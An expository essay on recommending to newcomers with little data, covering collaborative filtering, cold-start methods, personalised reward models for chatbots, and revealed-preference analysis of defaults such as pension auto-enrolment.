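# Inferring What Is Good for One Person from the Choices and Outcomes of Others

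## The newcomer, the default and three kinds of evidence

Many services have to recommend something to a person they have almost no information about. A film service has to fill a new subscriber's first screen, a pension scheme has to put a new employee's money somewhere, and a chatbot may have to answer a question about careers from two lines of biography. They make up for this with information about other people: what people in a similar position chose, how those people fared, or a reconstruction of what this person would have wanted. Economists, doctors and philosophers have long argued about when such an inference is sound and what it entitles anyone to do, and software designers now face the same questions.

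A newcomer is someone about whom a service has little or no individual data when it must recommend something. A person's good is whatever makes their life go better for them, whichever theory of well-being is right. One newcomer has just opened an account with a film service and has watched nothing on it yet. Another is 24, has a biology degree and no settled plans, and has typed a few sentences about herself into an advice tool to ask what occupation she should go into. A bad guess would waste an evening at most for the film newcomer, but could waste several years for the career newcomer.

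She is no longer unusual. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. After filtering for unique users, the researchers classed about 38,000 conversations, roughly 6% of those remaining, as requests for personal guidance, and 26% of these concerned work and careers. Claude's users are not representative of the public. A survey by the polling firm Gallup gives a broader picture, but only of young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and that 68% of them had asked an AI system for advice.

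### Something has to come first

A service with no data on a newcomer still influences what they choose, because any screen or list has to put something first. Netflix puts its strongest recommendations at the top of the page and at the left of each row. Alphabetical order would favour films whose titles begin with A, and an empty page with a search box would favour whatever the newcomer had already heard of. Each of these designs has a default, which is the option a person gets, or sees first, if they do nothing.

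Placement also changes what people do. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. They estimated that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it, though that chance starts out small because thousands of titles compete. In their simulations, replacing Netflix's system with a popularity ranking would cut viewing by 12%, and replacing it with random recommendations would cut viewing by 16%, so recommending at random also affects what people do.

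However, mere exposure explains little of why people watch what Netflix recommends. The same researchers compared a user whom the system selected for a recommendation with an average user who did not receive it. Exposure explained 6.8% of the difference in their chances of watching, the user's existing inclination explained 51.3%, and targeting explained the remaining 41.9%, since the system tends to recommend a title to the people whom a recommendation will influence most. People watch much of what Netflix shows them because it suits them. This is less reassuring for the film newcomer, because a service with no viewing history has little basis for targeting, and exposure presumably accounts for more of a recommendation's effect.

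*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) attributes to recommendations about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026. The percentage appears to come from a 2015 article, and it includes films that people would have searched for anyway.

For the career newcomer, the closest evidence is a randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions in their chats. Among participants who discussed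 careers, the figure was 64.8%. Even when automated graders rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% reported following it. These figures are self-reported, and following career advice may have meant only updating a CV. Still, with rates this high, an adviser can't treat its first suggestion as a harmless starting point.

### The cold start

Engineers call the newcomer's situation the cold-start problem. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 220 papers on the problem, defines it as modelling users or items with few or no recorded interactions. The survey groups the remedies by where the missing information comes from. A service can use descriptions, such as a film's genre or a user's profile. It can also use networks, such as who is friends with whom, or a person's history on another service. The newest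 source is the general knowledge a large language model has learned from a vast body of text. A career chatbot relies heavily on this last source, so the "other people" behind its advice are largely people who happened to write about their working lives.

Netflix handles the matter more simply. It asks a new member to choose a few titles they like, and a member who skips the question gets a "diverse and popular set" to begin with. Why popular? Aridor and colleagues give a small model that makes the reason easy to see. They write the value of title *j* to viewer *i* as

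U<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + θ<sub>ij</sub>

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the title's general popularity and θ<sub>ij</sub> is the part peculiar to this viewer. Their own concern is with obscure titles, which too few people have watched for the system to work out who would like them. In the model, a recommender that fails to identify a viewer's best title shows the most popular one instead. The film newcomer presents the same difficulty from the other side, as a viewer with too few titles. The service has no information about any of her θs, and the model draws them all from the same distribution, so the expected value of each title is μ<sub>j</sub> plus a constant. The best single guess is therefore the most popular title.

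The best guess can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the leading title is the favourite of 30% of viewers. A service that shows it to every newcomer then fails to show 70% of them their favourite. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of Netflix's system with one that engineers kept improving. The improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and total viewing rose. We would expect this result if the older system had been showing some people hits because it lacked better information.

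A cold start does not last long for the film newcomer, because her own viewing soon supersedes the titles she picked at the start, and recent viewing counts for more than old. The career newcomer, by contrast, will hold only a handful of occupations in her life, each for years, so no tool will ever have thirty of her past careers to learn from. A person always remains something of a newcomer to large choices, so the quality of the evidence from other people matters most for those choices.

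### Choices, outcomes and traces

That evidence comes in three kinds, which people easily confuse. The first is what similar people chose. For example, viewers who liked the same three films as the newcomer went on to watch a certain fourth, and biology graduates often go into laboratory work or teaching. The second is how similar people fared, such as whether those viewers finished the fourth film and were glad they had watched it, or whether the graduates were healthy, solvent and content ten years later. The third is the newcomer's own behaviour, however little of it there is, such as watching a trailer to the end or leaving a summer job after a week.

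Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A record of people's choices doesn't show how those choices turned out. A record of outcomes usually gives an option's average effect, the mean difference it makes across a group, which may differ from its effect on any one member. The people who took a path may also have differed from the start from those who did not, so if teachers are content, teaching may not be the reason. The newcomer's own traces concern the right person, but there are few of them, and a click can reflect a passing impulse.

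In practice, services mix these kinds of evidence. Netflix lists a member's own activity, the tastes of similar members and facts about the titles among its inputs. It leaves out age and gender, so "similar" means similar in viewing. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* that once enough users share data, a system may build a fairly accurate profile even of someone it has less data about. They think this could be good in medical research but a problem in recruitment or finance.

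### Three questions and one old assumption

Accuracy depends on what a service is trying to infer. This might be what the newcomer will choose, her considered preference (what she would want when informed, attentive and free of passing impulse), or what is good for her. At eleven at night the film newcomer will very likely start another episode. Asked that morning, she might have said she wanted one episode and then sleep. She could be mistaken, though, about whether the sleep would have been better for her.

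Netflix's account shifts between these. It begins with the likelihood that a member will enjoy a title and ends with improving predictions of "what you're most likely to watch". This shift is common enough that theorists build it into their simplest models. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) describe an idealised recommender that represents each user and item as a point in a mathematical space, calculates the user's affinity for every item, and offers the one with the highest score. The model equates affinity with benefit to the user. They then list reasons why the ideal fails, including that a user's benefit comes from long-term engagement with the service and never from a single match. Milano and colleagues similarly point out that a shop may count a recommendation as good if it ends in a purchase, and a news site may count clicks, but a service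 meant to help people decide needs some understanding of their goals.

People who infer welfare from choices rely on the idea of revealed preference, which holds that what a person chooses shows what they prefer. The idea goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable purchases, without treating utility as a quantity inside the head. His central condition was that choices be consistent. If a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she should not on another occasion buy the second when she could have afforded the first. This condition doesn't address whether either basket is good for her. Inferring her welfare from her purchases requires two further assumptions, that her choices show what she prefers and that what she prefers is good for her.

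Defaults cause errors at the first of these steps. In the model that Aridor and colleagues use, a recommended title gets a bonus *b* for the searching it saves, so viewers judge it by U<sub>ij</sub> + b. Suppose a viewer values one film at 5 and another at 4, and the bonus is 2. If the system recommends the second film, she watches it, because 4 + 2 is more than 5. An analyst who inferred her preferences from her viewing would get them backwards, and a system trained on that record would pass the mistake on to the next newcomer.

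Inferring what is good for a person from what they prefer is also unreliable. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe someone who appears to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos, which research suggests harm people with that condition. It is unclear whether the service should refuse her explicit request. In the British advice trial, high uptake of the advice brought no lasting benefit. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, and no different two to three weeks later. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user led to better results than impersonal advice, but the advice group still did no better than the hobby group.

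### What would count as good for her

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On that view, the best evidence for the career newcomer is how people in each occupation feel from day to day, and their choices matter only as clues to those feelings.

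Desire-based theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Most defenders restrict this to what the person would want if well informed, since people often want things out of ignorance. On this view, the main evidence is the newcomer's own behaviour and the choices of similar people who knew what they were choosing. Teachers' cheerfulness matters only to the extent that she wants cheerfulness from a job.

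Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The evidence to look for is again outcomes, but a satisfaction survey would miss many of the outcomes that matter.

The theories often agree, since people tend to want and enjoy work that also keeps them healthy and among friends. They can disagree about something like a doctor's early training, which may be miserable even though the doctor firmly wants it and achieves a lot. A designer who decides whether the career tool should score occupations by mood, regret or health is also choosing between these theories, perhaps without noticing.

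### Where the views part

The most widely used approach is collaborative filtering, which predicts how a person will rate or choose an item from the ratings or choices of other users, treating similar people's choices as evidence of taste. Some economists use only the choices of consistent choosers, people who would choose the same option whichever option were the default, to set the default for everyone else. Others look at outcomes instead of choices, comparing how people's lives went after each option, or ask someone who has had the experience what it was like. Another line of work tries to infer what the newcomer wants from their own behaviour, allowing for haste and habit. When a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives may use substituted judgement, which means deciding by asking what the patient would have chosen.

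Two philosophers have raised objections that more data would not obviously remove. Owen King objects to "presumptuous attribution", which is ascribing an aim to someone mainly because similar people have it. Such a guess might wrong the person even if it is correct. L. A. Paul worries about transformative experiences, which teach a person something she could not have learned without them and change what she values. Having a child is the standard example. If medical school would change what the career newcomer cares about, it is unclear whether her present or later preferences should decide whether she goes.

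Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue for using defaults to steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Their test for when this is justified is that it must make people better off "as judged by themselves". The test doesn't settle whether the judgement before or after the choice counts, how many people a default may fail if it serves the rest, or when a service may use a default instead of asking people what they want. The career tool could ask its newcomer a few more questions before naming an occupation, and much of the disagreement is over how far her answers should outweigh what happened to everyone else.

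## Similar users' choices as evidence of taste

If two people have agreed about twenty films, they will probably agree about the next one. Collaborative filtering relies on this regularity. A service needs only a table of users' ratings, without knowing why people agreed or what the films are about, so the same method works for jokes, songs or restaurants. It works because ratings correlate across both users and items, as Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) note in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*.

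This inference is also easier to check than most guesses about what is good for someone, because anyone can hide some of a person's ratings, predict them and count the errors. Enjoyment is most of what a film can give the film newcomer, so predicting her rating well comes close to predicting what would benefit her. The gap between liking something and being better off for it is much wider with an occupation.

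### Neighbours

In the oldest version of the method, the service looks for the newcomer's "neighbours", meaning users whose ratings resemble hers, and averages their opinions of a film she has not seen. Some people are generous with points and others are stingy, so the service works with how far each neighbour's rating lies above or below that neighbour's own average. Its prediction of the newcomer's rating for item *z* is

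r̂<sub>0</sub>(z) = r̄<sub>0</sub> + [ Σ<sub>n</sub> s<sub>n</sub> (r<sub>n</sub>(z) − r̄<sub>n</sub>) ] / Σ<sub>n</sub> |s<sub>n</sub>|

Here r̄<sub>0</sub> is the newcomer's average rating, r<sub>n</sub>(z) is user *n*'s rating of the item, r̄<sub>n</sub> is that user's average, and s<sub>n</sub> is the user's similarity to the newcomer, usually measured by the Pearson correlation over the items both have rated. The correlation is 1 if their ratings rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. A user with opposite tastes gets a negative weight, so his dislike of a film raises its predicted rating for the newcomer.

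*Tailored Recommendations* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2020) gives a small example that shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Two users, here called Tom and Maya, have each rated five films from 0 to 10, and the newcomer has rated three of them.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 3 | 4 | 6 | ? | ? |
| Tom | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Maya | 1 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

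On the three films they share, the newcomer's ratings have a correlation of about 0.76 with Tom's and exactly 0 with Maya's, so the prediction uses only Tom's ratings. Tom rated film d one point below his average of 6, so the formula predicts that the newcomer will rate it one point below her average of 4.33, at 3.33. Tom rated e two points above his average, so the prediction for the newcomer is 6.33. The service would now rank e above c, which the newcomer rated 6.

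This is odd, because both Tom and Maya prefer c to e. The problem comes from mixing real ratings with predicted ones. Tom's ratings range from 2 to 10 and the newcomer's from 3 to 6, so two points above average mean less from him than they would from her. The same formula would have predicted 8.33 for c, well above its prediction for e, but the service uses her actual rating of 6 instead.

A service can tolerate this fault, since it seldom has to rank a film the newcomer has seen against one she hasn't. The order of d and e matters more, because she has seen neither, and the remedy that Danan and colleagues propose reverses it. They look for a "virtual guide", an imaginary user whose ratings are a weighted sum of real users' ratings and match the newcomer's exactly on every film she has rated. The only such guide in this example averages Tom's and Maya's ratings for each film. Its ratings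 for the first three films are 3, 4 and 6, the same as the newcomer's. Its ratings for d and e are 7 and 4.5, so d comes first and e falls below c. Much of the change is due to Maya, whose ratings look nothing like the newcomer's on their own but match them exactly when averaged with Tom's.

### Two principles and a theorem

Danan and colleagues derive virtual guides from two requirements. Their Acceptance principle requires the recommendation to preserve any preference the newcomer has expressed for one item over another. Their Pareto principle requires the recommendation to rank one item above another if all the other users prefer it. They prove that a recommendation satisfies both principles if and only if it can be built from a set of virtual guides, ranking one item above another when every guide agrees. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences follow expected utility theory, the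 standard theory of choice under risk. It also assumes that the two principles do not conflict, as they would if the newcomer clearly preferred one item and everyone else preferred the other.

Whether a service should care about the theorem depends on the Pareto principle, which is easier to accept in economics. Economists normally apply it to decisions that affect everyone whose preferences they count, where overriding a unanimous preference seems hard to defend. Tom and Maya won't be watching the newcomer's film, so their ratings matter only as evidence about her. If her tastes run opposite to theirs, their agreement that c beats e is evidence that she would prefer e. Danan and colleagues allow for this with a weaker principle, under which the recommendation need only follow the others when they are all indifferent between two items, and the weights can be negative. Unanimity must also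 be rare on a service with millions of users. How often real systems violate the principle is left to later work.

The guide's perfect match to three ratings is also only weak evidence that it will get the fourth right. Danan and colleagues had three quantities to adjust (a weight for Tom, a weight for Maya and a constant), and with as many quantities as ratings, an exact solution nearly always exists if the weights may be negative.

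Inference is harder with fewer ratings. Suppose the newcomer has rated only a and b, Tom has not yet rated d, and Maya has not yet rated e. When two people have rated only two films in common, and each gave those films different ratings, their correlation is exactly 1 or −1. The standard formula therefore treats Maya's taste as a perfect match for the newcomer's and Tom's as the exact opposite. It gives film c 0.375, which ranks c below a, even though both Tom and Maya rated c higher than a.

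Many virtual guides fit the newcomer's two ratings. They all put c above a and d above b, but they disagree about much of the rest. One puts d at the top and another puts e there. Danan and colleagues show that a service that respects both principles, and never reverses a ranking as the newcomer rates more films, must keep all the guides and leave the disputed comparisons open. If she has rated one film or none, which is when the service most needs a rule for weighting other users, the theorem puts no limit on how much weight each of them should get.

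### A few numbers per person

Another family of methods became popular during Netflix's public competition to improve its predictions. Matrix factorisation starts from the idea that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences in taste. The service describes each film by a short list of numbers and each viewer by a matching list of weights. It predicts viewer *i*'s rating of film *j* by multiplying the two lists together and adding up:

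p<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>i1</sub>r<sub>1j</sub> + w<sub>i2</sub>r<sub>2j</sub> + … + w<sub>iB</sub>r<sub>Bj</sub>

The r's belong to the film, the w's belong to the viewer, and B is the number of dimensions. The service searches for the r's and w's that best reproduce the ratings it has. Nobody decides in advance what each dimension represents, but some may resemble something familiar, such as how violent or sentimental a film is.

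Ten thousand viewers and a thousand films make ten million possible ratings, but with ten dimensions the service needs only 110,000 numbers to predict all of them. Because other people's ratings determine the films' numbers, the service only has to learn a newcomer's own ten weights. Ten weights are still a lot to learn from two ratings, so in practice engineers add a penalty that keeps a new user's weights close to a standard value until her ratings justify changing them.

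### When to follow the crowd

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, used data from Jester to determine how many ratings a newcomer needs before it helps to look for people with similar taste. Jester is a website on which 73,421 people rated jokes from −10 to +10. The researchers used 14,000 participants who had rated all 100 jokes. Such complete data are unusual, since in most similar datasets only a small fraction of users have rated even the most popular items. The complete ratings let the researchers treat a person as if she had rated only a few jokes, then check their predictions for the others against her actual ratings.

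The researchers randomly divided the participants into communities of 250, about the number of stable relationships a person can maintain. Each person in turn served as the decision maker, with experience of between 5 and 75 jokes. The researchers took 25 other jokes, formed all 300 possible pairs, and tried to predict which joke in each pair the person would find funnier. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times with different communities and jokes.

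The strategies ranged from pure averaging to pure similarity. A person could follow the average rating of the whole crowd, or of everyone whose ratings correlated positively with hers (the "similar crowd"). She could also weight everyone's ratings by their similarity to hers, follow a "clique" of the ten most similar people, or copy the single most similar person, her "doppelgänger".

With the least experience, the whole crowd and the similar crowd did best, and one of these two averaging strategies was best for more than four fifths of participants. The clique and the similarity-weighted crowd overtook the whole crowd only after about 15 jokes, and the clique overtook the similar crowd after about 35. With 75 jokes, averaging was best for only 10% of participants. The ideal clique size also fell with experience, from about 100 people to about 30.

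Across the 14,000 participants, the true correlation between two people's tastes averaged 0.11. For a typical person, it varied across her peers with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and a similarity strategy has to detect these differences. But if she estimates a correlation from only five jokes, chance moves the estimate by about 0.5 in either direction, roughly four times that standard deviation. The peer who seems most similar to her, out of 249, is then usually someone who happened to laugh at the same five jokes. With 75 jokes, the chance error falls to about 0.12, and the real differences start to become detectable.

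Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. The crowd average is biased because it treats everyone as having the same taste, but it does not depend on which few jokes a person has heard. A similarity strategy can adapt to her taste, but it then also adapts to chance patterns in a small sample.

Using similar people's ratings also helped less than one might expect, even when experience was plentiful. *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported the share of pairs that each strategy got right at the highest level of experience, 90 jokes. The crowd average got 62% right, the clique and the similarity-weighted crowd about 64%, and the doppelgänger only 59%. Copying a random person gave 54%, and a rule that looked only at the length of the joke gave 57%. The best method, at 65%,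 found jokes that people had rated similarly to the target joke and used the person's own ratings of those. Humour may be an unusually hard case, since people agree about it so little.

These results support giving the film newcomer a popular starting set, as Netflix does for members who skip its opening question. If similar people become better guides than the crowd after about 15 shared experiences, she will soon reach that point, but the career newcomer never will. Analytis and colleagues suggest that people who lack shared experiences could judge similarity from other cues, such as age, profession or personality, but their simulation did not test how well such cues work. A career tool uses such cues when it matches the career newcomer to others by her age, 24, and her biology degree, and Owen King's moral objection applies to this step.

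### People with unusual tastes

The averages hide large differences between people. Analytis and colleagues described each participant with two measures. Mean taste similarity is the average correlation between a person's tastes and everyone else's, and it is high for people with mainstream tastes. Dispersion in taste similarity is how widely those correlations vary. A person with a low mean and high dispersion disagrees with most people but has tastes similar to those of a few, while someone with a low mean and low dispersion has hardly anyone with similar tastes.

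After 25 jokes, following the whole crowd predicted correctly more than 70% of the time for people with very mainstream tastes, but did worse than a coin toss for people whose tastes ran against the crowd. For this second group, following the clique was the best strategy even with little experience.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that services might use in practice. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, tested five algorithms, including neighbour methods and matrix factorisation, on ratings of films, jokes and photographs of faces. They measured how often each algorithm ranked a pair of items in the same order as the user did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On the film data, the EASE algorithm averaged 61.3%, with 82.3% for the best-served 1% of users and 43% for the worst-served 1%. The worst-served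 1% scored below chance in all fifteen combinations of algorithm and dataset, and Analytis and Hager conclude that a small group of users would be better off with random recommendations.

Some of this must be bad luck, because the worst 1% selected after a test will include some users whose few test items happened to go badly. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023) warn in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning* that evaluations of individual users may be unreliable when they rest on too few interactions. But luck alone would not produce results so closely related to taste. On the faces and the jokes, which every user had rated in full, mean similarity and dispersion together explained between 64% and 86% of the variation in how well an algorithm served different users. On the sparser film data, they explained between 12% and 54%. BioMed Central's *Algorithm-Generated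 Music Recommendations* describes a similar result from music streaming, where fans of hard rock and ambient music may get less accurate recommendations than fans of pop.

*Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) argues that collaborative filtering favours popular items and makes recommendations more alike, even when the data are clean and the designers mean well. The effect can be stronger when a service learns from what it has already recommended.

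The crowd average is the best guess for a newcomer about whom the service has no information, but it is a poor guess if her tastes are unusual. The service could do better by finding the few people who share her tastes, but it needs her ratings to discover that they are unusual. If the starting screen is full of hits, her reactions will reveal little, since nearly everyone likes those films. The service could learn more by including a few films that divide people sharply. This would make the first screen slightly worse for the typical newcomer, so a service that judges itself by its average result has little reason to do it.

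Li and colleagues tried to correct the bias more directly by giving errors on poorly served users more weight in training, and they report a better balance across users. This helps only users with enough data for the model to learn from. For a user with a low mean and low dispersion, there may be no useful pattern to learn, because no group of other users resembles her.

### Systems compared with friends

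A new user's friend has seen her bookshelf and heard her complain about films for years. If collaborative filtering can predict her tastes as well as that friend can, using only a few of her ratings, the case for it is strong even where its accuracy looks modest.

In an early test, from around 2001, people preferred their friends' recommendations to those of online systems. Sinha and Swearingen, in *Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends*, asked 19 people, mostly students at Berkeley, to try three online systems for either books or films. They registered under false email addresses, so the systems had only the ratings participants gave on the spot. Three friends of each participant also recommended three items each, leaving out anything they had already discussed with the participant. Participants found 85% of the friends' recommendations good, against 46% of the systems'.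 67% of the friends' recommendations and 33% of the systems' were both interesting and new to them.

The participants knew which recommendations came from friends, and several said they trusted those more. Yet when Sinha and Swearingen asked which source had given the best set overall, 11 of the 19 chose one of the systems. Seven mentioned that the systems suggested things they had not heard of. Aridor, Gonçalves and their colleagues argue that a recommendation can only help if it changes what a person does. A less accurate adviser may therefore be more useful if its suggestions are less familiar. Sinha and Swearingen also found no sign that participants minded rating more items to get better results, which matters when deciding whether to ask a service's new users a few more questions.

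Yeomans, Shah and colleagues reached the opposite result on accuracy in a later study, *Making sense of recommendations*. They compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, choosing humour because it should give human judges many advantages. According to *It's No Joke*, a summary of press coverage of the work, the researchers recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and used 33 jokes. The system outperformed strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it.

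The two studies set different tasks. A friend who recommends a book can choose from everything she has read and will pick something she is sure of. A person who predicts reactions to a fixed list of jokes has to judge all of them, even when she has no idea what her partner would think. The systems had also improved between the two studies. Analytis and colleagues reviewed this small literature in 2017 and called the results inconclusive, with people doing better in some settings and algorithms in others. The joke study does show that a large table of other people's ratings can predict someone's reactions better than a person close to them can. A wife may know her husband's sense of humour well and still predict his reactions badly if she relies too much on her own.

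### Fitting a chatbot to a new user

Engineers have recently applied the same idea to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit the scores so that preferred answers score higher. The standard assumption is that the probability of preferring answer *i* to answer *j* depends on the difference between their scores:

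P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

If one of two answers scores one point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time. Developers typically pool everyone's comparisons into a single reward model, so its scores reflect the choices of the whole group.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with several and gives each user a personal set of weights. This is matrix factorisation again, with answers in place of films. One score might be higher for detailed answers and another for brief ones, though the model learns its scores from the data and they may not have such clear meanings. A language model can produce endless answers, so a table could not list scores for all of them. *LoRe* instead trains a function that calculates the scores from the text of the question and the answer. For a new user, it keeps this function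 fixed and uses her few comparisons to fit her weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

They tested the method on three sets of data, and measured how often it predicted which of two answers a new user would prefer.

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One model for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
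| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The simulated users are the weakest evidence, because the researchers created each of them by mixing ten existing reward models in different proportions, which gave them exactly the structure the method assumes. PRISM is much more informative, because it records the preferences of 1,500 real people from 75 countries. Bose and colleagues learned the shared scores from 643 of them and tested on another 643. A gain of ten percentage points from about four comparisons is remarkable, given that the joke raters needed to rate about 15 jokes before similarity helped. The gain on the Reddit data was much smaller, although each new user supplied 50 comparisons. That test included only 20 new users. The gain rose to about six points when the researchers had fewer comparisons from existing users.

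The PRISM result is more consistent with the joke study than it first appears. Two other personalisation methods, tested on the same new users, scored 58.2% and 59.0%, below the single model for everyone. They had more freedom to adapt to each user than Bose and colleagues' method, but too little data to use it well. Bose and colleagues' method estimates only a few weights per person, and the text of an answer carries information that a joke's number alone does not. So personalisation can help a new user after four comparisons, but only if the method has very little to learn about her.

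The starting point then becomes important, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns it. The method also represents each user's preferences as a weighted mix of shared scoring functions. It searches for a common set of starting weights that a few comparisons can adjust to fit as many different users as possible well. These weights need not match the average user. If most people are close to the average and a minority are far from it, starting somewhat nearer to the minority could make little difference to the majority, because their own comparisons would soon correct the weights. A user who has made no comparisons would presumably get the starting weights as a default.

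Both methods learn which answers a person prefers to read, and this preference is closer to a taste in films than to a choice about how to live. Suppose the career newcomer compares four pairs of answers and picks the warmer, more encouraging one each time. The system will correctly infer that she likes encouragement. If it then recommends medical school in an encouraging tone, her comparisons have shaped the tone, but the recommendation itself needs other evidence.

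## Defaults copied from people who chose carefully

Many records of choice come from forms that already had one answer ticked, and some of the people in those records never made a decision. A service that copies their choices for a newcomer may only be copying an earlier designer's default. Joke ratings avoid this problem when each person starts from a blank scale.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, illustrate the problem with an invented internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. When customers have to give permission, 40% do. When the company assumes permission unless they object, 65% don't object. Most customers therefore seem to prefer privacy under the first policy but not under the second, though nothing suggests that their wishes have changed.

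Courts face a similar difficulty when a contract leaves something out. They usually apply a majority-based default rule, which supplies the term that most parties would have wanted. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019), in *Consumertarian Default Rules*, use car hire to show how hard it can be to identify that term. Most customers would presumably like their spouses to be allowed to drive the car. But if this costs the company ten dollars a day and the average customer would pay only five, it is unclear whether customers want it in the contract. Strahilevitz and Luguri would rather fill the gap with whatever consumers expect, which is easier to measure with a survey. Goldin and Reck still rely on choices, but they count only those of consistent choosers, who choose the same option whatever the default.

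### Choosing against the default

Consistent choosers are hard to identify, because most datasets show each person choosing only once, under one default. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions to get around this:

1. The default does not change what people prefer. A customer who wants privacy wants it under either policy.
2. Which default a person faces has nothing to do with how she would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
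3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. If a default sways people at all, it sways them towards itself. Nobody gives permission only when permission is not the default.

Let Y(0) be the share of people who take an option when it is not the default, and Y(1) the share who take it when it is. The people in Y(0) went against the default. By the fourth assumption, they would also have taken the option if it had been the default, so they are consistent choosers, and by the third they prefer it. The same reasoning applies to the people who turn the option down when it is the default. Their share is 1 − Y(1), and they are the consistent choosers who prefer to go without. The second assumption allows us to add these two shares together, although they come from different groups of people. The share of consistent choosers who prefer the option is then

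Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

In the privacy example, 40% of customers give permission even when the default is to refuse, and 35% refuse even when the default is to give permission, so 75% are consistent choosers. Of these, 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%, prefer to give permission. The other 25% of customers follow whatever the default is, so we can't infer what they want from their choices.

The fourth assumption is less important than it looks. Suppose 10% of customers are contrarians who reject any default. They account for 10 percentage points of the 40% who give permission under one policy, and 10 of the 35% who refuse under the other. Excluding them gives the true figure, 30 / 55, or about 55%. Contrarians always add equally to both groups, so they pull the estimate towards one half. If the formula gives more than half, the true share is at least as high.

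### Pension enrolment at one American firm

Goldin and Reck applied the formula to a large American health-care and insurance firm that changed its pension default in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up for the plan, and 49.1% did. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them at 3% of salary unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. In both periods, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary.

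If the default were not to enrol, 49.1% of employees would still join, and if the default were to enrol, 14.1% would still opt out. These consistent choosers make up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them preferred to enrol.

Employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics, which supports the second assumption. Enrolment was higher under the new default in every group that Goldin and Reck could examine, as expected if the fourth holds. They also considered whether employees might have taken the default as advice, which could have changed what they wanted. If so, employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically might have moved their own contributions to the default rate, but they did not.

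The first assumption can fail elsewhere. *Default pull* describes a 1998 experiment in which law students advised clients in imaginary contract negotiations. The law's default terms affected which terms the students preferred.

The third assumption is the hardest to check. Someone might turn down a pension under both defaults because she gives too much weight to having cash now, and the formula would record her mistake as a preference. Goldin and Reck found some reassurance in the firm's staff turnover. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years, so enrolling was worth less to anyone who expected to leave soon. Goldin and Reck grouped employees by pay, age and sex, and found that the groups with the strongest preference for enrolling were also the most likely to still work there two years later. A straight line accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups.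 We would expect this if consistent choosers had sensible reasons for their choices, but the same pattern could also arise if younger and poorer employees were both more impatient and more likely to leave.

### The employees who followed the default

The other 36.8% of employees enrolled under one default and not under the other. Extending the 77.7% to them raises a selection problem, because the consistent choosers are not a random sample of the workforce. They resisted a default, and whatever led them to resist may be connected with what they wanted.

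At this firm, other things equal, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The 77.7% figure therefore gives more weight to the preferences of better-paid employees.

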